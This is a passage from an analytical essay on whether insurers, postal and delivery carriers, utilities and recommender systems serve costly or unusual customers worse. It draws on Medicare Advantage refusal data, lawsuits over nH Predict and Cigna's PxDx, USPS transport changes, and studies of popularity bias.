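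The inspector general came closest to measuring wrongful refusals directly in 2022. Its reviewers sampled requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019 and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, according to the Senate report, insurers would have wrongly refused 84,812 requests over the whole year. Transfers to facilities after a hospital stay were among the most common wrongful refusals, often because the insurer had claimed that a cheaper setting would be enough. But the sample included many kinds of service, and the 13 percent figure does not show whether refusals of expensive care were wrong more often than refusals of cheap care.

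### Savings at the three largest insurers

The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. They worked for the subcommittee's majority party, and their report accuses the companies of deliberately using prior authorization to raise profits, but the refusal rates come from the companies' own records.

| Insurer | Skilled nursing, 2019 and 2022 | Rehabilitation, 2019 and 2022 | Long-term care hospital, 2019 and 2022 |
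|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4%, 12.6% | 43.6%, 71.4% | 53.7%, 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1%, 6.3% | 55.4%, 51.3% | 57.3%, 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8%, 19.7% | 39.3%, 48.1% | 61.7%, 72.5% |

Refusals rose with the price of the setting at every company in every year from 2019 to 2022, except at Humana in 2020 and 2021.

UnitedHealthcare's figures are the hardest to explain by need. Rehabilitation requests to the insurer rose from 34,476 in 2019 to 46,395 in 2022, but the number it approved at first review fell from about 19,400 to about 13,300. Even if all 11,900 additional requests had been unjustified, they would account for only two thirds of the additional refusals. Medicare's admission criteria had barely changed, apart from some temporary relaxations during the pandemic, and the investigators found no sign that members had become healthier. UnitedHealthcare could have been too lenient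 in 2019, but need alone cannot explain the change in its decisions.

A regulator that looked only at the company's overall refusal rate would have missed the change. That rate rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, because care after hospital stays makes up a small part of all requests.

CVS's documents show that an insurer can save much more by refusing care than by handling requests efficiently. In 2022 the company estimated that 225,000 refusals of inpatient care across all its insurance business had saved it $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per refusal. It expected to save at most $13.3 million by automatically approving up to 174,000 requests, or about $76 per request. In March 2022 it put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

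CVS also tested software that could either approve an inpatient request or pass it to a person. The company counted an approval as a mistake if its staff thought they should refuse the request. The mistake rate was 1.5 percent at a setting meant to maximize savings and 2.1 percent at one meant to maximize approvals. Over nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, that difference added more than $8 million in medical costs and turned a projected saving of $3.6 million into a loss of more than $400,000. Such mistakes were ten times as common for care after a hospital stay as for ordinary hospital admissions. CVS did not put the software into use until 2023, and then only for skilled nursing.

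In training sessions, Humana described long-term care hospitals to its reviewers as a "high-cost intervention". Its refusal rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022, though the end of pandemic exceptions probably explains part of the rise.

In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal. One of them wrote that the aim was to make the correct decision early. The investigators suspected that the company meant to correct only the refusals that patients were likely to challenge. An insurer with such predictions could save a lot of money by approving care only for people who would appeal, but the emails do not show that UnitedHealthcare did this.

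### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict is software that naviHealth uses to forecast how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, based on similar patients in the past. In November 2023, the families of several patients sued UnitedHealth, saying that it had used the software in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care.

Two widely repeated claims about nH Predict remain allegations. STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the software forecast. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the plaintiffs also say the software has a 90 percent error rate. They base this on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. Even if that share is correct, it is weak evidence about the much larger number of decisions that nobody appealed. The inspector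 general's 97 percent overturn rate for naviHealth has the same limitation, and it concerns admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is largely about the notices that end coverage for patients already there.

The Senate report gives one suggestive example, a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019. A naviHealth document forecast 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on the seventeenth day.

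UnitedHealth denies that its nH Predict software makes coverage decisions. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the software is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The nH Predict software probably has little to do with the highest refusal rates. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals. The plaintiffs had offered no contrary evidence. Yet naviHealth refused about 70 percent of requests for those two settings, so its staff evidently refused expensive care without it.

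The case is ongoing. The court dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents about the software's purpose, the savings it expected on care after hospital stays, and the pay and evaluation of the staff who recommended that care. The company does not have to disclose the software's data, rules or source code. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1 gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their expert witnesses. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18, includes no judgment and no decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients.

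### Cheap claims and Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system is evidence that insurers put pressure on small claims as well as on their most expensive cases. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and picks out claims that do not match Cigna's list of accepted combinations. A company doctor then signs off on the refusals in batches. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that it used the system to check the codes on common, low-cost procedures.

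If a doctor earns $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of review costs five cents, so an insurer can gain by refusing even a $50 blood test. PxDx therefore fits the refusal rule described earlier, that when review is cheap, ordinary claims risk refusal as well as expensive ones.

Patients also have little reason to fight over a small bill. The plaintiffs who sued Cigna in California allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. If so, Cigna could wrongly refuse claims very often and rarely have to pay them. But some of the refusals were presumably right, since a test that does not match the patient's diagnosis may well be unnecessary or wrongly coded.

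Cigna calls the lawsuit baseless and says only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, as Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The judge has narrowed the case, agreeing with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

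In August 2026 another plaintiff withdrew, but the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) does not affect the claims of the two remaining plaintiffs. Twelve days later, the two sides asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by October 29, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) also mentions a similar class action in Connecticut that shares witnesses with this one.

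### Paying reviewers a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but in January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial of it in six states. Under the WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), technology companies use AI and human clinicians to review requests for a short list of services, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of its work.

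A simplified formula shows what such a company would gain by refusing a request. The figures are invented.

1. Start with a benchmark, the amount Medicare usually pays for the service, say $8,000.
2. Subtract a discount for spending that would have fallen anyway, say 10 percent, which leaves $7,200.
3. Multiply by the company's payment rate, say 10 percent, which gives $720.
4. Adjust for quality. A score of 0.95 reduces the payment to $684.

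Because the benchmark is an average for the service, the company would earn $684 whether the patient was frail or healthy, so it would have no financial reason to single out the sickest people who need that service. But it would earn only $68.40 for refusing a service with a benchmark of $800. If both requests take the same time to review, the company has ten times as much financial reason to look for faults in the more expensive one. The quality adjustment would protect patients only if wrongful refusals lowered the score enough to make them unprofitable. If the $684 refusal reduced the company's later payments by $100, the company would still gain $584.

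WISeR has other safeguards. Only a qualified clinician can refuse a request, doctors can resubmit requests as often as they like, and the model excludes emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay. A Medicare Advantage plan has a stronger incentive to refuse care than these companies do, because it keeps the whole saving.

### Members who leave when they fall ill

An insurer also saves money when an expensive member leaves. Medicare Advantage members can return to traditional Medicare, and several studies have found that sick people do so more often than healthy ones.

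The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2017 on 126 Medicare Advantage contracts that an unusually high number of members had left. In 35 of them, people in poor health were on average 47 percent more likely to leave than people in better health. Those who left these contracts often mentioned trouble seeing the doctors they wanted or getting care. In 2021 the GAO found that Medicare Advantage members in their last year of life moved to traditional Medicare at more than twice the rate of other members. Covering those who moved cost the government $422 million more in 2016 and $490 million more in 2017 than it would have paid their plans.

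Momotazur Rahman and colleagues reported in 2015 that 17 percent of Medicare Advantage members in long-term nursing home care switched to traditional Medicare between 2010 and 2011, while 3 percent of people in such care with traditional Medicare switched the other way. Among people who had used home health care, the figures were 8 and 3 percent.

These departures are consistent with plans giving costly members worse care, but plans may not be driving anyone out deliberately. A healthy person may choose a plan for its low premium and later want a specialist outside its network. The figures may also understate how many sick members are unhappy, because in most states, companies that sell supplements to traditional Medicare can turn away people with existing illnesses once their first chance to buy has passed. Someone with cancer may stay in a private plan because traditional Medicare without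 a supplement would put no limit on their bills.

### Injury claims and Colossus

Insurers outside health care face the same temptation with serious injuries. After a car crash, an insurer may owe the injured person compensation for pain and lasting disability as well as medical bills. Since the 1990s, many American insurers have used a program called Colossus to estimate these amounts. An employee enters the injuries, the treatment and any permanent impairment, and Colossus returns a suggested settlement range. Each insurer adjusts, or "tunes", the program using past settlements.

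In 2010, the insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an investigation by state regulators and to change how it managed and tuned Colossus. In 2012, the Consumer Federation of America argued in *Low Ball* that insurers could use tuning to reduce payments across the board, for example by leaving court awards and large settlements out of the data.

If an insurer tunes Colossus to lower every estimate by 10 percent, someone with a sprained neck might lose $500 of a $5,000 settlement, and someone with a spinal injury $20,000 of a $200,000 one. Most of the savings might then come from severe injuries, even though everyone lost the same percentage. Leaving the largest settlements out of the data used to tune the program would probably hurt severely injured people more than a uniform cut, because those settlements mostly went to people like them. But the settlement with Allstate does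 not show how any underpayment was distributed, so Colossus is better evidence that insurers can hold down payments on large claims than that they do.

### Evidence that could separate need from cost

Refusal rates, appeals and internal documents don't show how many of the refused patients needed the care, but a blinded clinical review could. Researchers would collect both approved and refused requests for the same service and match patients by diagnosis, age and ability to look after themselves. They would remove the insurer's name, the price and the decision from each file, and ask several clinicians whether the patient needed the care. Using several clinicians matters because a different reviewer might have reached very different conclusions in the rehabilitation audit.

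The researchers could then compare patients whom the clinicians judged to be in equal need of care. If insurers refused 10 percent of them when a stay cost $16,000 and 30 percent when it cost $24,000, medical need could not explain the difference. Prices for the same service also vary between facilities because insurers negotiate them separately, so the researchers could compare similar patients who asked the same insurer for the same care at different prices.

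Such a study would need only about 700 refusals in each of two groups. If 10 percent of refusals were wrong in one group and 15 percent in the other, a sample of that size would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The 19 insurers refused about 10,000 rehabilitation requests in June 2024 alone.

Some of the data may soon exist. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of individual case files, according to Awesome Capital. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect details of requests and refusals by service, and expects to require them from all plans starting in 2027. KFF doesn't expect those figures to be available for several years. The figures will show more clearly what care insurers refuse, but someone will still have to read the medical records to find out whether the patients needed that care.

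## Whether delivery networks shift delay onto customers who are costly to reach

Delay is easier to study than refused medical care, because a day's wait is simple to measure and a planner can value it equally for everyone. Suppose a carrier receives one parcel a day for a remote farmhouse and one for a flat on an existing route, and counts each day a parcel waits as a $2 cost. A trip to the farmhouse costs $30, and a stop at the flat costs $1.50.

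If the carrier visits every k days, the parcels it brings have waited between zero and k − 1 days, or (k − 1)/2 on average. Delay therefore costs k − 1 dollars a day. The total daily cost in dollars is 30/k + (k − 1) for the farmhouse and 1.5/k + (k − 1) for the flat.

| Days between visits | Farmhouse, total cost per day | Flat, total cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $16.00 | $1.75 |
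| 3 | $12.00 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $10.00 | $4.30 |
| 6 | $10.00 | $5.25 |
| 7 | $10.29 | $6.21 |

The cheapest plan is to visit the flat every day and the farmhouse every five or six days. More generally, suppose a visit costs v, a stop receives n parcels a day, and each day of delay costs d per parcel. Visiting every k days then costs an average of v/k + nd(k − 1)/2 per day, which is lowest when k is close to √(2v/(nd)). Because of the square root, a stop that costs four times as much to reach gets half as many visits.

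In the farmhouse example, the carrier counts the farmhouse's delay in full, at the same rate as the flat's, yet the farmhouse's parcels still wait two days or more on average. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the fault lies in what operators count. Undercounting the delay would make the wait longer. If the carrier valued a day's delay at $1, the best interval between deliveries would be eight days.

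The carrier may not have treated the farmhouse badly. Daily visits would cost $24 a day more than visits every five days and prevent only $4 worth of delay, so a farmer who had to pay for the visits would also choose to wait. Daily visits would be the cheapest plan only if a day's delay cost more than $30, as it might for medicine. A carrier that applies an average value of $2 to every parcel will deliver such urgent parcels too infrequently.

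### Average distance and greatest distance

Carriers also have to decide which van goes where. A planner could minimize the latest arrival, a minimax objective, instead of the total distance.

Suppose a depot has parcels for 20 houses in a village 10 kilometers away and for one farm 30 kilometers beyond it. A van travels at 60 kilometers an hour and needs two hours to deliver in the village. One van can do the whole round in 80 kilometers, reaching the farm after 2 hours 40 minutes. If it went to the farm first, the last house in the village would wait 3 hours 10 minutes. Sending a second van straight to the farm raises the total distance by 25 percent, to 100 kilometers. The farm gets its parcel after 40 minutes, and the longest wait falls to 2 hours 10 minutes.

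The same choice arises when planners place depots or ambulance stations. The p-median problem is to place p stations to minimize people's average distance from the nearest one. The p-center problem is to minimize the greatest value of that distance. For example, a town of 900 people and a village of 100 might be 40 kilometers apart on a straight road, with money for only one ambulance station.

| Position of the station | Average distance | Greatest distance |
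|---|---|---|
| In the town | 4 km | 40 km |
| 10 km from the town | 12 km | 30 km |
| Halfway | 20 km | 20 km |

Halving the greatest distance can make the average distance five times as large. How much a fairer plan raises the average depends heavily on the layout, although mathematicians have proved general bounds for some problems.

An ambulance station placed to minimize the average distance would stay in the town even if the village were 400 kilometers away, because each kilometer it moved toward the village would bring it closer to 100 people and farther from 900. The village is neglected because it has too few people to affect the decision, while the farmhouse is under pressure because the carrier visits it less often as the trip gets more expensive. A second ambulance station would remove the conflict, so in practice the dispute is often about whether to pay for one.

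### The Postal Service's 50-mile rule

The US Postal Service has made a decision much like the one about the farmhouse, but for most of the country. Trucks used to visit most post offices at least twice a day, dropping off mail in the morning and collecting outgoing mail in the afternoon. They ran mostly empty, and local transportation used only 21.4 percent of its capacity in fiscal year 2023, according to the Postal Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Opinion on the Operational and Service Standard Changes* (2025).

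Under the Regional Transportation Optimization program, the morning truck also collects the previous day's outgoing mail, so no afternoon trip is needed. A letter mailed at noon therefore spends the night at the post office. The program covers a ZIP Code if any post office in it is more than 50 miles by road from its regional processing center. By the Commission's count, it covers 24,413 of the 33,699 offices that collect mail. Those offices average 137 miles from their regional center, compared with 25 miles for the rest.

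The Postal Service used a model of 23 areas, based on an earlier pilot, to estimate the program's savings. The model predicted that local transportation costs of $2.82 billion a year would fall by 33 percent, or $930 million. Managers lowered the estimate to $651 million to allow for uncertainty. About 160 million people live in the areas the program will cover, so the projected saving is around $4 a year per person.

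Mileage in the model fell by only 7 to 8 percent. The Postal Service said it could also save on layovers, when it pays contractors to wait between the morning and afternoon trips. But it could not tell the Commission how many layovers there were or how long they lasted.

The square-root rule suggests that how often mail is collected from an office should depend on both how much it sends and how far away it is. The Postal Service based eligibility on distance, with exceptions for operational reasons such as high volume. It had tried 25, 50 and 100 miles in a pilot around Richmond, Virginia, and told the Commission that it had not determined that 50 was the best radius. The Commission thought that setting a separate threshold for each center, or basing thresholds on travel time, could save money while slowing less mail.

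The Postal Service conceded that separate thresholds might save more, but its *Postal Service Response to Commission Recommendations* (2025) kept the single threshold, partly because it was easier to administer and explain. So some of the delay may come from the wish for a simple rule, and a more thorough attempt to minimize costs might have spared some remote customers.

### Counting letters or counting places

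The Postal Service told the Commission that most of the effects would fall on urban communities, but the Commission concluded that rural communities would suffer disproportionately. Both used the same proposed delivery times but counted different things.

The Postal Service counted pieces of mail, and by that count only 6 percent of the mail in the classes the Commission regulates most closely would get a longer promised delivery time. Most of the mail in those classes comes from businesses that sort it in advance and mostly bypass local collection. But 39.3 percent of single-piece First-Class letters, the ordinary stamped kind, would get a longer promised delivery time.

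The Commission counted pairs of places, each made up of the ZIP Code where a letter starts and the wider area where it ends up. It argued that counting pieces of mail would obscure what happens in areas with little mail, because areas with more mail dominate the total. For stamped letters, delivery would slow for 64.0 percent of pairs with a rural origin and 38.3 percent of the others. The share rose from 47.0 percent in the most urban of ten categories to 72.9 percent in the second most rural, then fell to 67.4 percent in the most rural.

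In its *Response of the United States Postal Service to the Advisory Opinion* (2025), the Postal Service objected that the Commission's method gives pairs of places that exchange almost no mail as much weight as busy pairs. The criticism is fair, but the Postal Service's own volume figures lead to nearly the same result. Rural areas sent 15 percent of stamped letters and 25 percent of those that would slow down. This means about 65 percent of rural letters would slow down, compared with 35 percent of other letters. Most of the affected letters are urban only because most letters are urban. These figures are rough because the Postal Service had to use collection-box counts it knew to be inaccurate to estimate where letters started.

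The Postal Service also argued that the delay is small. Nearly all affected letters would take one extra day and still arrive within the existing five-day limit. Most people receive much more mail than they send, and the plan would speed up some of the mail rural customers receive. The Postal Service denied any unequal impact beyond what follows from distance. It also pointed out that distant offices send less mail every year while the trucks cost more to run. With these arguments, the Postal Service defended shifting delay onto customers who are costly to reach but did not refute the claim that it is doing so.

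### What happened to service and costs

The Commission could only advise. The Postal Service adopted the plan in *Service Standards for Market-Dominant Mail Products* (2025) four weeks after the opinion, and the extra day took effect that April.

*Network Changes*, a December 2024 audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, found that transportation spending in the 15 pilot regions was $7.13 million higher than in the same period a year earlier. On-time scores fell, especially for rural customers. Supply Chain Dive reported that by July 2024, fewer than 65 percent of stamped letters from rural areas in six of the regions were on time. A comparison with the previous year cannot show what would have happened without the pilot, but it does not support the projected savings.

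The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of Postal Service's Network Changes* (2026) provides the best evidence on the national program. By May 2026, the Postal Service had introduced the program in about 17,600 of a planned 27,700 ZIP Codes. The completed program will cover 86 percent of the rural population and 45 percent of the urban population. The auditors also compared promised delivery times before and after the 2025 changes.

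| Type of mail | Slower in ZIP Codes in the program | Slower in other ZIP Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Stamped First-Class letters | 80.4% | 1.8% |
| Presorted First-Class letters | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Periodicals | 81.9% | 1.5% |
| Marketing mail | 47.0% | 0.8% |

On a few routes, the time allowed for delivery grew by more than a day. A letter from one corner of Vermont to another now has four days to arrive instead of two, although the state is only 157 miles long. Letters between Pierre and Rapid City in South Dakota, 172 miles apart, went from three days to five.

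First-Class Mail from ZIP Codes in the program was also late more often. Its on-time rate was at first nearly 8 percentage points lower than elsewhere, and the gap grew after the Postal Service allowed the extra day. Management replied that the comparison is unfair because the affected ZIP Codes send mostly stamped letters, while the others send mainly commercial mail, which is easier to handle. This difference probably explains some of the gap. On-time rates for periodicals and marketing mail did not differ significantly, and the main ground parcel service did about as well in both kinds of area.

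On-time rates understate the delay because an operator that sets its own deadlines can improve its score by extending them. If a letter used to arrive in three days and now arrives in four, the Postal Service counts it as on time under the new standard.

The Postal Service does not track savings by initiative, and the auditors could not say how much this program had saved. Total transportation spending fell by $755 million between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, or by about $3 billion after adjusting for inflation. Spending on air transport fell by $1.6 billion over those years, while spending on highway contracts rose by $646 million and on the Postal Service's own transportation workers by $504 million, so the overall saving came from flying less mail. Some of that mail moved to trucks, so the rise in highway spending does not prove that cutting trips to post offices failed.

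### Amazon's excluded neighborhoods

The Postal Service has said that it slowed collections because the trips cost too much. Amazon's choices about fast delivery are harder to interpret, because high costs, low demand and danger to drivers could each lead a carrier to exclude the same neighborhood.

In 2016 Bloomberg compared the areas where Amazon offered same-day delivery with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. In Boston, Amazon left out Roxbury, a largely Black neighborhood, while serving the neighborhoods all around it. Amazon said it did not consider race and had chosen areas that were within reach of its warehouses and had many members of Prime, its paid subscription. After the report, it extended the service to Roxbury and other excluded areas.

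Amazon's drivers were already working on every side of Roxbury, so low demand explains its exclusion from faster delivery better than distance does. If a van costs $60 to send around a neighborhood, each parcel costs $2 to deliver when there are 30 of them and $6 when there are 10. But slow delivery gives people less reason to join Prime, so low membership may partly result from the exclusion. And Amazon added Roxbury soon after the bad publicity, so the cost was evidently not prohibitive.

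In December 2024 the District of Columbia's attorney general sued Amazon over deliveries to two largely Black ZIP Codes, 20019 and 20020, with about 48,000 Prime members. The lawsuit alleges that in 2022 Amazon secretly stopped using its own delivery vans there and gave the parcels to outside carriers, such as UPS and the Postal Service. According to the attorney general, the share of Prime parcels that arrived within two days fell from more than 72 percent in 2021 to 24 percent in 2024, compared with 75 percent in the rest of the District. Members in the two ZIP Codes paid the same subscription fee as other members.

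Amazon denies discriminating against or deceiving anyone. It says it changed its deliveries solely to protect drivers, after people targeted them in those areas. Neither distance nor low demand seems a likely reason, given the number of members in the two city ZIP Codes, so the safety explanation deserves to be taken seriously. A planner who gave proper weight to drivers' injuries might also restrict deliveries in a dangerous area. However, giving the parcels to another carrier may expose that carrier's drivers to the same danger, unless they work at safer hours or in a safer way.

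Delivery records could help show whether Amazon withdrew its vans because of danger or cost. If it withdrew them wherever attacks per 10,000 deliveries passed a certain level, regardless of the neighborhood's profitability, that would support its account. Cost would be the more likely reason if Amazon kept its vans in equally dangerous places where deliveries were cheaper. The lawsuit may not settle this, because the District sued under consumer protection law and the case largely concerns what Amazon told its customers.

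### Universal service obligations

A universal service obligation requires an operator to serve everyone, including customers it would lose money on. American law requires the Postal Service to provide "prompt, reliable, and efficient services to patrons in all areas." The agency must deliver to every address six days a week at uniform rates.

These duties have protected remote customers in some ways. The Postal Service cannot charge a farmer more for a stamp, and under the new program it still delivers to the farm six days a week and offers the same counter services. But the law gives it considerable freedom over how long a letter may take. An operator that cannot raise a customer's price or drop the customer can still save money by making the service slower. The Commission said that the plan appeared inconsistent with some of the Postal Service's basic duties, but it lacked enough information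 to decide whether the treatment of rural areas amounted to illegal discrimination.

Regulators can also set standards for speed. Until 2025 the British regulator Ofcom required Royal Mail to deliver 93 percent of first-class letters by the next working day nationally, and at least 91.5 percent in each of 118 postcode areas. The local standard was meant to stop Royal Mail from offsetting poor service in one area with good service in another, but it excluded three areas in the far north and islands of Scotland, which are among the most expensive to reach. Royal Mail missed the national standard in the year to March 2024, when it delivered less than 75 percent of first-class letters on time, and Ofcom fined it £10.5 million.

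Ofcom has since lowered the national target to 90 percent and added a rule that 99 percent of letters must arrive no more than two days late. The rule limits very long delays, but Royal Mail could meet it even if most of the remaining 1 percent were addressed to the same few islands.

### Worst-served electricity customers

Electricity regulators have faced a similar problem. They usually judge a network by its average interruption time, the total minutes customers spend without power in a year divided by the number of customers.

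Suppose a company supplies 9,900 people in a town, who lose power for 30 minutes a year, and 100 people on a rural line, who lose it for 20 hours. The average is 41.7 minutes. With the same money, the company could either shorten the town's outages by 10 minutes a year or halve those on the rural line. The town work would lower the average by 9.9 minutes and the rural work by only 6, so a company judged on its average would choose the town and leave the rural customers without power for 20 hours a year.

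The British energy regulator, Ofgem, has given companies separate funding for "worst-served customers." Under rules that began in 2015, these were customers who averaged at least four unplanned high-voltage interruptions a year over three years. A company can spend this money on a rural line without giving up an improvement in a town.

British companies must also compensate customers whose power stays off for too long. This gives a company a reason to repair faults quickly, but the payments may be too small to make it rebuild a bad line. If the company in the example owed each of the 100 rural customers £100 a year, it would pay £10,000 a year. Replacing the line for £500,000 would take 50 years to pay for itself, even if it ended the payments completely. The customers could expect a better supply only if the compensation were several times larger or the regulator funded the work.

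### Customers who pay for their own distance

A carrier has much less reason to delay deliveries to remote customers if it can charge them what it costs to reach them. UPS and FedEx add surcharges for deliveries to many rural and remote ZIP Codes. In the farmhouse example, a surcharge of $28.50 per visit would make the farmhouse as profitable as the flat, so the carrier would be willing to go there every day.

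The farmer would then have to pay for faster delivery or wait. Most would probably wait and combine their orders, so the average delay might not change much. But someone who urgently needed medicine could pay for immediate delivery, which is impossible when the carrier comes every fifth day regardless of what is in the parcel. This works badly for people who cannot afford the surcharge, which is one reason to charge a uniform price.

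Remote customers can also share the cost of a visit. If four households in the same valley each received a parcel a day and used one shared locker, the cheapest interval between visits would fall from five or six days to three. The carrier would then spend $10 a day driving to the locker, or $2.50 per household, compared with $5 to $6 a day for the farmhouse on its own.

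## Whether recommender systems serve unusual users worse and press heavy users harder

A streaming service pays about the same to recommend an obscure film as a famous one, whereas a carrier pays more to reach a farmhouse than a flat. If people with unusual tastes get worse recommendations, it is probably not because they cost more to serve. The heaviest users use more bandwidth, but they also see the most advertisements, so the service wants to keep them.

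### What a recommender minimizes

On Twitch, a live-streaming service, one model picks a few dozen channels from a catalog of millions and another puts them in order. Gu, Tavares and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*, describe how the ordering works. For each channel, the software predicts the probability that the viewer will watch briefly, watch for longer, chat, follow the channel or spend money. The channel's score is

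score = Σ wₐpₐ,

where pₐ is the predicted probability of action a and wₐ is the weight Twitch gives it. Suppose that brief viewing has a weight of 1, spending has a weight of 20 and the other weights are zero. A channel with a 30 percent chance of a brief view and a 1 percent chance of a purchase scores 0.5. One with chances of 40 percent and 0.1 percent scores 0.42, so it ranks lower although the viewer is more likely to watch it.

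If a model predicts with probability p that a viewer will take an action, its error on that record is −ln p if the viewer took the action and −ln(1 − p) if not. Training minimizes the average of these errors, while the ranking is meant to minimize lost engagement and revenue.

Frequent viewers supply about four times as many of Twitch's training records as newer and occasional viewers do, so they have more influence on the average loss. A developer could count everyone equally by averaging each person's losses first and then averaging across people. The Postal Service and its regulator disagreed about a similar choice, whether to count letters or places.

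A recommender system's prediction error is only weakly comparable to an insurer's bill. An insurer saves money when an expensive member goes without care or leaves. A prediction error costs a platform money only if the user then watches less, and the platform usually loses money when a heavy user leaves. Any pressure it puts on heavy users is therefore toward more use, while an insurer has a reason to push costly patients toward less care.

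### Users with uncommon tastes

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the choices of people with similar histories. The software can find thousands of such people for a fan of superhero films but perhaps only three for a fan of Hungarian silent comedies. With so few matches to use, it may recommend films that almost everyone watches, a tendency researchers call popularity bias.

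In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) measured how popularity bias affects different users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. They used about a million ratings by 6,040 people. They defined popular films as the most-rated fifth, and niche users as the fifth of people whose histories had the smallest share of popular films. They trained several standard algorithms, tuned them to similar accuracy, and compared the popularity of the ten films recommended to each person with that of the films the person had rated. The relative increase in popularity was largest for niche users under every algorithm designed to personalize recommendations.

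Part of that result comes from measuring the increase in popularity as a percentage. Suppose 10 percent of all users had rated the average film in a niche user's history, and 30 percent had rated the average film in a blockbuster fan's. If both received films that 40 percent had rated, the increase would be 300 percent for the niche user and 33 percent for the fan, about a ninefold difference. The niche user would still get the worse match, but the increase in percentage points would be only three times as large (30 versus 10). The study also did not test whether niche users disliked the popular films.

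*Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) summarizes later tests that measured accuracy directly for films, anime and music. Each dataset had 3,000 users, divided into equal groups by their interest in popular items. The table gives the average error in predicting a user's ratings or, for music, a measure of listening on a scale of 1 to 1,000. The nearest-neighbor method relies on similar users, and matrix factorization learns a short list of numbers to describe each user and item.

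| Data and scale | Method | Little interest in popular items | Medium | Strong interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 1–5 | Nearest neighbors | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Films, 1–5 | Matrix factorization | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Anime, 1–10 | Nearest neighbors | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Anime, 1–10 | Matrix factorization | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Music, 1–1,000 | Nearest neighbors | 54.32 | 46.76 | 49.75 |
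| Music, 1–1,000 | Matrix factorization | 42.47 | 34.03 | 41.14 |

Errors were largest for people with little interest in popular items in all six comparisons, but only 3 to 11 percent larger than for the most mainstream group. The choice of method sometimes made a bigger difference. For anime, matrix factorization cut the niche group's error by 0.36, leaving a gap of 0.06 between the niche and mainstream groups.

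Results for books are mixed. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*, tested nine algorithms and found that most did not match the tastes of niche readers, even though those readers had longer histories. Kalra and Daniil (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sorted readers by theme and found that those with niche interests got less personalized recommendations. But when Wen, Yi and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a standard model on Amazon book reviews for *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, niche readers were the best-served group. The model found 15.3 percent of the books they went on to review, compared with 12.9 percent for readers of bestsellers.

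Where unusual users do get worse recommendations, their rarity in the training data does not fully explain the gap. Kowald's groups were equal in size. In a simulation by Wen and colleagues, niche users supplied about a third of the ratings and still got the worst recommendations. A large group of niche users can have little in common, since one may like silent comedies and another Kenyan documentaries. How poorly users are served seems to depend on how many people share their particular taste, and counting niche users as one group hides this.

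Unusual users are often heavy users too. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, divided the users of three datasets at the median, both by activity and by the popularity of what they chose. Active niche users were about a quarter of the people and produced 38 to 45 percent of the interactions. Less active niche users were just as numerous but produced only 10 to 13 percent. Adding data from active niche users improved the average quality of recommendations across all users more than adding data from any other group.

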